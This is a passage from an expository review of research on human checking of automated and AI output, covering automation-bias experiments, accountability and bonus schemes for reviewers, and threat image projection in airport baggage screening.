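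| Experiment | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | Share of these who had opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, without failure exposure | 18 of 42 | 61% (11 students) |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 11 of 88 | 45% (5 students) |

In the experiment with three versions of the aid, students who caught the error opened about as many readings as those who missed it, but they spent more time on each one when the readings did not fit the diagnosis. The others kept to their usual pace. Before the aid failed, the two sets of students had spent about the same time on each reading, so an employer could not have told from the logs who would miss the error.

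Manzey and colleagues inferred from the timing that these students had stopped paying attention to what they opened. Answers to the recall questions in the early-failure experiment support this. Four of the five students who had opened everything and still agreed with the aid could not recall the evidence correctly, compared with four of the 77 who rejected the aid's diagnosis. The fifth knew what the readings showed but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid.

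However, what students remember is not a reliable record of what they looked at. The three students who wrongly remembered a normal nitrogen flow gave the value they would have expected if the aid's diagnosis were correct. They may have barely looked at the number, or they may have read it correctly and misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis. The timing data make the first explanation more likely, but they come from different students.

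Experiencing a failure might make people read more attentively as well as check more often. Consistent with this, commission errors fell by much more than a five-point rise in the share of readings opened would suggest. But the published counts of students who looked without taking anything in do not separate those who had experienced an early failure from those who had not.

### A week's delay and the timing of failures

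The Berlin students experienced the missed alarms or the early wrong diagnosis on the same day as the test. In a later experiment by other researchers, forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control task. Some worked with automation that detected and diagnosed every fault correctly, some with automation that gave wrong diagnoses, and some with automation that failed to detect faults. A week later, everyone took a three-hour test that included both a wrong diagnosis and a missed fault.

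People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. This fits the Berlin finding that practice with one type of failure does not protect against the other. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses also led to far more errors than missed faults did. That is a reason to train people on wrong diagnoses if a course has time for only one type of failure, at least for machines of this kind.

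The training had left the three groups with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test session. This alone does not show that the training had worn off, because trust and checking had diverged in Berlin. It does suggest that people's experience with a machine soon replaces the impression they formed in training.

*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) examined how the timing of failures affects trust. Participants operated a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system. Its errors came throughout the session, only in the first half, or only in the second half. The more recent the errors were, the less people trusted the system and the less reliable they thought it was.

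Sanchez's result on trust and estimates of reliability gives some support to putting failures at the end of a course, so that people start work while the memory is fresh. The Berlin students are a counterexample for checking, since they kept checking thoroughly for two hours after a failure at the very beginning.

Sanchez also found that people adjusted to the type of error they encountered, and that they relied on the machine differently when the alarm was on than when it was off. This is further evidence that people judge a machine's alarms separately from the absence of an alarm.

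### Students, small groups and frequent failures

The AutoCAMS findings come from engineering students who were studied for a few hours. Manzey and colleagues consider such students fairly similar to the people who operate industrial systems, but they acknowledge that complacency normally develops over months or years. Job experience may also matter. In Sanchez's study, people who had operated agricultural vehicles were less likely to rely on the automated alarms than people who had not.

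The aid also failed far more often than most real machines. In the missed-alarm experiment, it missed two of the ten training faults and then failed on three of the 14 in the test, so the training gave students a realistic idea of how often it would fail. If an alarm in a chemical plant missed one fault in 1,000, operators who had trained with an alarm that missed one in five would start work expecting 200 times too many misses, and they would relax a little with every correct alarm. The longest run of correct diagnoses after a failure in the Berlin experiments was 20, whereas an operator in a plant could easily see hundreds.

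Error rates varied widely even between similar experiments. Among students who had never met a wrong diagnosis, 74% followed their first one in the missed-alarm experiment, 43% in the comparison of three aids and 20% in the early-failure experiment. The number of preceding correct diagnoses does not explain this, because students who had seen 18 did much worse than those who had seen 20. Students in the early-failure experiment had an extra practice day and had to pass a test of manual diagnosis before taking part, which may have helped, but no experiment varied the amount of practice to test this. The differences between studies are as large as the effect of exposure to wrong diagnoses in some of them, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a course would work elsewhere.

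The experiments also don't let us calculate d', the measure of how well people tell wrong output from correct output, because neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues report how often students rejected correct diagnoses after meeting a failure. The students' d' may still have improved, because they responded to failures by consulting more evidence, and the readings in AutoCAMS clearly contradict a wrong diagnosis. A student who checks a correct diagnosis should usually find that it is correct. When the evidence is ambiguous, as in a blurred X-ray, the same wariness could lead people to reject more correct output.

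False rejections would reduce accuracy in AutoCAMS too. In the comparison of three aids, students with an aid diagnosed almost 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91% for students without one. Many students with an aid accepted its one misleading diagnosis, but across all 19 faults (18 ordinary ones and the misdiagnosed one) they still got about 18.6 right on average, compared with about 17.3 for students without an aid. Training that made people stop using the aid would therefore have led to fewer correct diagnoses overall.

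Both groups in each exposure experiment heard a warning, so the results show what exposure adds to a warning, but not how well exposure works alone or whether the warning had any effect.

### Pilots and a failing autopilot

Airline pilots already train for failures in simulators, but Dutch airline pilots still reported about three surprises a year from their automation in a survey cited in *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training* (Van Leeuwen, 2020). Van Leeuwen's experiment at Delft University of Technology trained pilots on some autopilot failures and then tested them on others. It does not extend the Berlin findings to professionals, because it addressed a different question.

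Twenty Dutch pilots trained for two hours in a full-motion simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. Each pilot practised five failures, such as a blocked airspeed sensor, twice. Van Leeuwen told ten of the pilots beforehand what would go wrong and how to respond. The other ten had to work this out for themselves on the first attempt, and did so in 42% of cases. The pilots then flew six test flights, four with a new failure and two with a failure they had practised.

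The two groups did not differ significantly on the main measures, such as how quickly pilots chose the best remaining autopilot setting, but with ten pilots in each group, only a large difference would have shown up. One of the repeated failures was a jammed elevator motor. Although every pilot had flown it twice that day, six of the 20 could not say what had gone wrong or what effect it was having. Rehearsing a failure does not guarantee that people will recognise it an hour or two later, even when they expect something to break.

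A larger experiment in the same simulator trained 45 pilots in three groups of 15. One group learned the solution to each training failure in advance, another had to find it without help, and the third had to find it with two hints. In the test, the pilots who had received hints correctly diagnosed 74% of the failures. Those who had worked alone diagnosed 51%, and those who had learned the training solutions in advance diagnosed 49%.

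The hints helped about as much with new failures as with practised ones. This is more hopeful than the Berlin results, in which practice with one type of failure did not help with the other. The reason may be that the Berlin students learned that a particular function could fail, while the pilots with hints practised using an autopilot's odd behaviour to work out which part had broken, which is useful for many failures. The new failures still affected the same autopilot, however, so the experiment does not show that the skill transfers to a different machine.

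In both Delft experiments, every pilot practised with failures, so neither can show whether exposure works better than a warning. The participants held instrument ratings, and some had commercial licences, but none were airline pilots, because the researchers excluded anyone with a type rating, the qualification for flying a specific complex aircraft such as an airliner. The researchers tested the pilots on the day of the training and told them they would be evaluated. Diagnosing a fault under those conditions is a different task from noticing one on a routine flight after months in which the autopilot has worked perfectly.

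## Accountability and pay as reasons to check

Practice, warnings and rehearsed failures change what a reviewer knows about a machine or expects of it, but not what she stands to lose if she misses an error. Even a well-trained reviewer may skip a check that brings her no benefit. Some researchers have therefore tried to give people a reason to check, by telling them they would have to answer for their decisions or by paying them for correct ones.

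### What a check is worth to the reviewer

A check can be worth making for an organisation but not for the reviewer, because most of the harm from a missed error usually falls on other people. Checking is worthwhile for her only when p × q × L is greater than c. As before, p is the chance of an error and q is the chance that a check reveals it. L is now the reviewer's own loss from a missed error, such as a forfeited bonus or a difficult conversation with her manager, rather than the total harm, and c is the time and effort she spends on the check.

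Suppose a pharmacist would pay 20p to avoid making a check, one dose in 50 is wrong, and a check catches seven errors in ten. Checking is worthwhile for her if a missed error costs her more than about £14, which is 20p divided by 0.02 × 0.7. If the program improves until only one dose in 500 is wrong, that threshold rises to about £143, and at one in 5,000 it rises to about £1,429. Each time the error rate falls tenfold, the cost of a missed error must rise tenfold to keep checking worthwhile.

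In practice L is often close to zero. The hospital may lose £500 when a wrong dose gets through, but the pharmacist loses nothing if nobody traces the error to her. If the hospital traces one missed error in ten, it needs a penalty of £1,430 to make her average loss £143 per missed error.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, reach a similar result for people who can either accept an AI's answer or work one out themselves. Let a be the AI's chance of being right, h the person's own chance, s the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer, and e the cost of the effort. Compared with being wrong, accepting is worth a × s on average, and working it out is worth h × s − e. Someone who wants the best return therefore accepts whenever

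a ≥ h − e/s

If 6p depends on the answer and the effort is worth 1p to the person, e/s is about 0.17. She then does best to follow an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than she is, even if she knows exactly how accurate both are. On this account, over-reliance can be a sensible response to the pay, and more information about the AI will not remove it.

### Answering for one's decisions

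Besides the prospect of losing money, reviewers can be given a reason to check by expecting to have to justify themselves to others, which psychologists call social accountability. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an early summary of the work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, notes that accountability had reduced many biases in judgement, but that nobody had established whether it would help with tasks such as flying. In Skitka's own results, students who felt that the automated aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors, which was a reason to try accountability.

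In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students on the simulated flights which part of their performance they would have to answer for. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as tracking, did not have this effect.

Accountability reduced omission errors, which the lesson about automation bias had not done. Someone who expects to answer for every event has a reason to keep looking at the gauges even when the aid is silent. The result for tracking fits this explanation, since being accountable for tracking gave students a reason to watch the moving target instead.

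Mosier and colleagues also imposed accountability on professional pilots, but it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data. Careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also describe the benefit as occurring in people who perceived themselves as accountable, which is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups.

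Pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. Students, who normally answer to nobody for their performance in a simulator, had more room to change. If so, accountability would help most in jobs where nobody asks who approved a wrong output.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students had to tell friend from enemy in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), 40 people worked alongside an AI agent, and the half who were held accountable spent longer on the task.

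*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an experiment running until December 2027, may separate accountability from trust more cleanly. Participants forecast product demand, and the experiment independently varies how much they trust an AI tool and whether they are accountable for its errors.

### Bonuses for correct answers

Higher pay has worked most clearly in a task where people can nearly always find the right answer if they make the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) gave 114 people difficult mazes and an AI's prediction of the correct exit. Each person earned a bonus of one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People followed the AI's wrong predictions less often when the bonus was higher.

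Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze, so they could see where it crossed a wall. By the study's estimates, this reduced over-reliance more than two and a half times as much as the fiftyfold rise in pay. Drawing the route lowers c, the effort a check takes, whereas the bonus raises L. Where a designer can make checking easy, doing so may reduce over-reliance more than paying people to do difficult checks.

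Pay made much less difference in a task where effort helped little. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked crowd workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers judged each review, saw an AI's prediction and then judged again. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on about half. Of the 85 workers in the analysis, 40 received flat pay. The other 45 could lose 80 cents of a bonus for each wrong answer on half of the reviews and ten cents for each wrong answer on the rest.

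Workers with 80 cents at stake switched to the AI's correct answers more often than workers on flat pay, and resisted its wrong answers about equally well. With ten cents at stake, workers resisted wrong answers less well than those with no penalty, perhaps because they had also faced the larger penalty and decided that the ten-cent reviews mattered less. Haduong and Smith interpret the 80-cent result as more appropriate use of advice. However, overall accuracy was 49% with penalties and 48% without, about the same as tossing a coin.

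In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people rate the accuracy of sentences written by an AI. They focused on sentences for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. Some raters could earn a bonus worth an hour's pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right.

The bonus did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Raters working alone scored 68.9% with it and 67.3% without it, while those who saw search results and quoted evidence scored 72.4% with it and 73.3% without it. The bonus also did not stop raters from following the fact-checker's mistakes when they could see its reasoning and verdicts. The only encouraging result was that raters working alone scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, which were also harder for people. That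 difference was barely significant. Practice may have improved accuracy more than the bonus did, since raters in a later round, who had more experience of such tasks, scored 74.1% on the uncertain sentences without help.

These results make sense if the effect of pay depends mainly on q. In a maze, someone who traces the route will find the error, so a larger L makes the effort worthwhile. A crowd worker who rereads a hotel review may learn nothing from it, and when q is near zero, the product of q and L stays small even if L rises. In crowd-work research reviewed by Holstein and colleagues, performance pay likewise raised quality only on tasks where more effort produced better work. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error needs training or better evidence before a bonus can help.

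In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that telling people about a £6 bonus did not significantly change their accuracy or their deference to a language model. The 192 participants questioned the model about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and the researchers told half of them about the bonus. It depended on whether an AI that imitated their questioning would become at least ten percentage points more accurate, not on whether they answered correctly. Because of this, and because nobody earned the bonus, the study provides little evidence about ordinary performance pay.

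*ChatBench* (2025) compares two pilot studies in which people answered mathematics questions, alone or with a chatbot. In 19 of 27 comparisons, average accuracy was higher when people received a small bonus for each correct answer. But the comparisons include people working alone, so the bonus may have made participants work a little harder in general without making them better at catching the chatbot's errors.

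### Paying people to work independently

A bonus for correct answers gives reviewers less reason to check as the machine improves, because they can usually earn it by agreeing. Holstein and colleagues therefore propose an extra bonus for reviewers who work out the answer themselves and get it right. In their model, the extra bonus exactly offsets the effort when it equals e/h, where e is the value of the effort in money and h is the chance that the reviewer's own answer is right. If the effort is worth 1p and the reviewer is right half the time, the bonus should be 2p. Reviewers receive it whether or not the machine was wrong, so the incentive to check doesn't shrink as errors become rare.

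In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw an AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or chose from 16 categories themselves. One group earned 6p per correct answer. A second earned 3p per correct answer, plus another 3p if they had chosen it themselves. The third also earned 3p per correct answer, plus another 6p if they had chosen it themselves and the AI was unsure about the image.

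| | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label where the AI usually did better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted the AI's label where people usually did better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually did better | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Accuracy where people usually did better | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
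| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less willing to accept the AI's label, but mostly on images where accepting it was a good idea. On images where people usually did better than the AI, participants on ordinary pay already accepted its label only 22% of the time, so there was little over-reliance to reduce.

Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved overall accuracy and the general one significantly reduced it. But these differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to establish with 60 people in each group. The seven-point gain on images where people usually did better is more promising but also uncertain. The change in people's willingness to accept the AI's label is far too large to be due to chance.

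Some of the apparent independence was not real. People who chose to answer for themselves still entered the AI's label, which they had just seen, 45% of the time with the general bonus, 32% with the targeted one and 17% with ordinary pay. Some of these matches may have been honest agreement, but several participants said they chose to answer for themselves, which took longer, to collect the money even when they agreed with the AI.

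### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known experiment on effort and AI quality is *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge candidates only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he could tell which decisions were right. He randomly assigned recruiters a perfect AI, a high-performing one, a lower-performing one or none, and they knew which type they had.

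Recruiters with the higher-quality AI judged candidates less accurately than those with the lower-quality AI. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI improved over time. These effects came from the more experienced recruiters. Their independence helped them correct a weak AI but made them less accurate with a perfect one, because whenever they disagreed with it, they were wrongly rejecting its advice.

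All of the recruiters had the same incentive to choose the best candidates, so Dell'Acqua's experiment tests how effort responds to the quality of the AI, not whether incentives work. In the formula, it varied p and held L constant.

Dell'Acqua's model shows why a better AI might lead to worse decisions. A recruiter sees the AI's recommendation and estimates the probability that a candidate is good. If a correct decision is worth 1 to her and investigating costs C, she investigates only when that probability is between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, she follows the AI whenever its recommendation makes her more than 90% sure that the candidate is good or bad. A more accurate AI makes her that sure about more candidates, so she investigates fewer. Mistakes occur only when the AI is neither useless nor perfect, because she investigates everyone with a useless AI and has no need to investigate anyone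 with a perfect one.

In the model, an investigation always reveals the truth, which real recruiters cannot count on. The recruiter is also no worse off with the better AI, because she could still investigate everyone if she preferred. The extra mistakes hurt the employer. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular account by the writer Ethan Mollick in which the recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless". In the model, they skip checks only because those checks have become less valuable to them.

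Dell'Acqua concludes that an organisation may sometimes get better decisions by giving its staff a less accurate AI. The organisation could instead keep the better AI and raise L, but his experiment cannot show whether that would work.

### False rejections, slower work and gaming

Large penalties for missed errors can give checkers a reason to reject everything. Suppose one dose in 500 is wrong and a pharmacist loses £150 for each error she misses. Accepting a dose without checking it costs her 30p on average. Checking it costs her 29p: 20p in effort and an average of 9p in penalties for errors she still misses. If sending a dose back costs her only 5p, she loses least by sending back every dose without looking. An employer who raises the penalty for missed errors therefore has to penalise needless rejections too.

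It is hard to say whether real incentives cause more false rejections, because many experiments report only over-reliance or overall accuracy. The experiment with hotel reviews measured how workers responded to correct advice, and higher stakes made them more willing to accept it. In the image experiment, people who stopped accepting the AI's better labels still scored slightly higher on those images, so their independence mainly slowed them down rather than making them less accurate.

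The group with the targeted bonus was slightly more accurate, but it worked more slowly and so gave fewer correct answers in its five minutes. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 for ordinary pay. Google DeepMind's bonus also slowed raters down, and it didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

People put their effort into whatever earns the reward. Those who re-entered the AI's label for 3p were doing what the scheme paid for. Google DeepMind's scheme had a similar weakness, because raters needed to complete only six ratings to qualify. Someone who is right 67% of the time has more than one chance in three of reaching 80% over six sentences, but only about one in eight over 25, the number that raters in an earlier round completed in an hour. Jain and colleagues do not report that raters exploited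 this, but the rule favoured those who did less work.

### When the bonus stops

None of these studies reports how well people checked after the accountability or the bonus ended, so they provide no evidence that either one leaves a lasting habit.

In the maze experiment, some people moved from 50 cents to one cent halfway through, which could have given a first indication of whether people who get used to checking for higher pay continue when it drops. The main comparison combines them with people who moved from one cent to 50, so it does not show this.

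In the image experiment, people offered the targeted bonus accepted the AI's label on 10% of the images that carried the bonus and 45% of those that did not. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the images without a bonus were those where the AI was confident. But on those images, people offered the targeted bonus were no more accurate than people on ordinary pay, so there is no sign that paying for effort on some images improved their work on the others.

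The participants were also mostly people with no stake in the work beyond the session. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which used novices. After five years under the same bonus, a pharmacist might have made checking a routine, or might have learned which checks her employer counts. Until someone measures whether checking continues after such a bonus ends, an employer should budget for it as a permanent cost.

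## Fake threats in airport baggage screening

Bonuses give reviewers a reason to look for errors, but reviewers still rarely find one. For more than twenty years, airports have addressed this problem with software that inserts stored images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-rays of passengers' bags, so that screeners, the officers who inspect the X-rays, regularly see threats. This is the longest-running use of planted errors on professionals.

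Baggage screening is only partly comparable to checking an automated system's work. A conventional X-ray machine produces an image but doesn't flag threats, so the screener is searching for threats herself, not checking whether the machine is right. If she misses a bomb, it is not an omission error in the sense of overlooking a problem because no alarm sounded. But almost everything she looks at is fine, as it is for someone who checks a reliable machine.

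### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the share of images that contain a target.

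The effect also occurs in experts. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes how Wolfe's group added test cases to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists who screened for breast cancer. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a single sitting that they knew was a test, they missed 12% (WBUR, 2011). Wolfe told WBUR that the important result was the gap between the two figures, and that the 30% was not a measure of the radiologists' performance.

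When targets are rare, searchers seem to change how suspicious an object must look before they call it a target and how long they search before giving up. They look at fewer objects in each image and answer "no target" sooner, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Some misses may also happen because a person who has pressed the same button 99 times presses it again before thinking. The evidence for this is mixed, since making people answer more slowly reduced the effect of rarity in one experiment but did not help in another.

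Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, with their criterion for reporting one shifting by about 1.8 standard deviations. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

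If rarity mainly moves the criterion, then a remedy that moves it back will raise false alarms along with catches.

### A burst of frequent targets

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried in 2007. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did adding a second, more common kind of target. Detection rose only when the experimenters interrupted long stretches in which targets were rare with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. False alarms rose as well.

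Caruso and colleagues report that the gain lasted when targets became rare again, with people still more willing to say "target" in the low-prevalence blocks that followed a burst. They cite a later study by Wolfe's group with the same result. But a block is one stretch of an experiment, so the finding doesn't show that a burst on Monday morning would still help on Tuesday.

Feedback helped in the bursts, but it can also do harm. In the pooled experiments, the criterion shifted considerably more when people received feedback after every image than when they received none. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. During a burst, they learn from the same kind of feedback that targets are common. In one experiment, Schwark and colleagues told people that they had missed targets in images that contained none, and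 this also improved detection of the rare targets. People apparently adjust to how common they believe targets are, even when they are wrong.

### How threat image projection works

The airport technology, called threat image projection, uses a library of X-ray images of threats. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes a European airport where each library held about 1,000 images, with every object shown from four angles. The software picks a passenger's bag and a threat at random, then merges the threat into the bag's X-ray at a random position. The screener sees the combined image while the real bag is in front of her.

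If a screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted a fake one. If it had, the fake disappears and she inspects the bag again. If it had not, a colleague searches the bag by hand or tests it for traces of explosive. If she overlooks a fake, the system notifies her. It logs every hit and miss.

Airports plant threats in roughly 1% to 4% of bags. If t is the share of bags with a planted threat and r the share with a real one, the share of images in which the screener sees a threat is

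t + (1 − t) × r

Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a real threat. Without fake threats, a screener who inspects 150 bags in a 20-minute spell would see a threat about once every 667 spells. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of bag images contained a fake threat, or about one in 34. At that rate, she would see four to five threats per spell, and about 2,900 fakes for each real one.

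That is a huge increase, but 2.9% is still rare by laboratory standards. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2% to 5% of images. In Wolfe's first experiment, people missed a far larger share of targets when targets appeared in 1% or 10% of images than when they appeared in 50%. Projection should therefore weaken the low-prevalence effect but not remove it.

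Particular kinds of threat also remain rarer than threats overall. One of the airport's libraries contained about 150 knives and 52 items that were not bombs, guns or knives. If the software chose each image equally often, a screener would see a knife in about one bag in 230 and one of the 52 other items in about one in 660. A new type of weapon that is not in the library would appear even less often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game, and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

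### Whether projection improves detection

Regulators in many countries require projection, so it is hard to find comparable screeners who work without it. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. The average catch rate rose over the four years to nearly 90%. Projection may have made the screeners better, but they also had training and growing experience, and the airport may have become better at selecting staff. Or they may simply have learned to recognise the fake images, since the airport replaced as little as 10% of them each year.

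The same researchers also had results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these, and those who were better at catching fakes were also better at catching the real items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of success, or a catch rate of roughly 85% instead of 79%. This is good evidence that projection measures a relevant skill, but not that it produced the skill.

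*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a controlled test of planted targets in simulated breast screening. The planted targets raised the number of detections, but false alarms almost tripled in one experiment, and participants became no better at telling targets from non-targets. This is what one would expect if planting targets only made people more willing to report one.

The cabin-baggage data can't show whether fake threats also lead airport screeners to raise more false alarms. The system Buser and colleagues studied counted all rejected bags without a fake together, whether the screener had mistaken a hairdryer for a gun or had correctly spotted a bottle of more than 100 ml. Some airports can measure false alarms better with checked baggage, because those screeners work away from the passengers and the software can show them complete images of invented bags, some of them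 harmless. Rejecting a harmless one is clearly a false alarm.

Projection also creates a risk. A screener who has only seen fake threats may suspect a bomb, press the button, learn that the system planted nothing and conclude that the bag is safe. The message actually means that whatever she saw is in the bag. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests, in which the object is real and the system has planted nothing.

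### Judging one screener

Screeners in the European Union whose projection scores fall below a threshold must take extra training, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores. These consequences are fair only if the scores reflect more than luck. The usual measure of this is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners.

The software chooses bags, threats and positions at random, so one screener may get a pistol in an empty rucksack while another gets a knife turned edge-on behind a laptop. Even if all the fake threats were equally hard to spot, a screener who catches 80% in the long run could easily score anywhere from 72% to 88% on a sample of 100.

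More fakes give a more reliable score. If a score has reliability r₁ and the airport then collects k times as many fakes, the new reliability is

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Buser and colleagues confirmed that this standard formula fits projection data. In the earlier years, about 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. By the formula, doubling the number of fakes would raise reliability to 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82. Test specialists recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual.

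As the average catch rate approached 90%, screeners' scores bunched near the top, and the airport needed more fakes to tell them apart. In the last half-year, scores with a reliability of 0.8 required 324 fakes per screener, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. None had seen the 728 needed for 0.9. The recommended remedy is to replace the easiest images once the average nears 90%.

Hofer and Schwaninger had found the same problem in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005). Among 333 cabin-baggage screeners, whose scores were nearly all high, reliability never exceeded 0.58, even with seven months of data. Among 74 checked-baggage screeners, who had harder images, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

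They also found that cabin screeners' alarm rates on bags without a fake ranged from 0% to 19%. Some of those alarms were justified, but a threshold based on catches alone rewards screeners who stop bags readily.

### Fakes that look fake

A planted error trains people to find real ones only if it looks like a real one. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their airport. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. A bomb might appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or float at an angle above neatly packed belongings. Sometimes the object looked right but was placed where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

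Screeners could learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers tested how much the flaws help by giving the images to 83 other screeners. Threats that lined up badly with the other contents were easier to catch, but threats that seemed to pass through another object were not. The researchers estimated that correcting the alignment in every image would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

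Unrealistic fakes therefore inflate the scores slightly. The experiment doesn't show whether years of practice on these fakes make screeners worse at finding real threats, which have no such flaws. A simple improvement would be to stop projecting threats onto loose items in trays. About 45% of those images had one of these flaws, compared with 7% for bags and suitcases.

### Twenty minutes of training a week

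Screeners also train on computers away from the checkpoint, more to learn what threats look like than to change what they expect. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, a study by McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, people practised finding knives in X-rays of cluttered bags over five sessions. They became faster and more accurate. Recordings of their eye movements showed that accuracy improved only because they recognised the knives better, as they did not get better at scanning the bags.

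A trial at two mid-size European airports tested regular training on working screeners. At the first airport, 97 screeners used an adaptive program for about 20 minutes a week, and 112 used a conventional one. At the second, 84 used the adaptive program and 79 used a different conventional one. The adaptive program started each person on clearly visible threats, then rotated them, covered them with other objects and put them in fuller bags as the person improved. After each image, it showed whether the screener had been right and highlighted any threat. Each session contained 150 to 300 images.

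All the screeners took the same test at the start and again after three and six months. The test showed each of 128 bags twice, once with a threat and once without, to measure both detections and false alarms. The groups at each airport started at the same level. After three months, the adaptive group's d' was about one standard deviation higher than the other group's at both airports, and it improved further by six months. The first conventional program produced no improvement, and the second produced only a little. Home-made bombs, initially the hardest category, became as easy to detect as guns. Detection of knives improved least.

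Half of the threats in the test also appeared in the adaptive program. Each of the others was new but similar in shape to one in the program. After three months, the gain on these new threats was about 70% to 77% as large as the gain on the familiar ones. The training therefore transferred substantially, though only to objects that looked like the practised ones. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues (2005) found that performance fell sharply when they replaced the practised objects with new ones from the same categories, which suggests that people had learned particular objects rather than general types.

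The comparison somewhat favoured the adaptive program. The test ran inside that program and used nearly the same screen, so the program's users were already familiar with it. This cannot easily explain why detection improved so much for bombs and so little for knives, but it may have widened the gap between the groups. Half of the test images also contained a threat, and the people taking the test knew they were being assessed. The test therefore measured how well they recognised threats, not how alert they were on an ordinary shift.

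There is a further question about d' itself, which assumes that the impressions made by targets and by harmless images vary equally. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, argues that images with a threat vary more, and uses an alternative called dₐ:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(catch rate) − s × z(false alarm rate))

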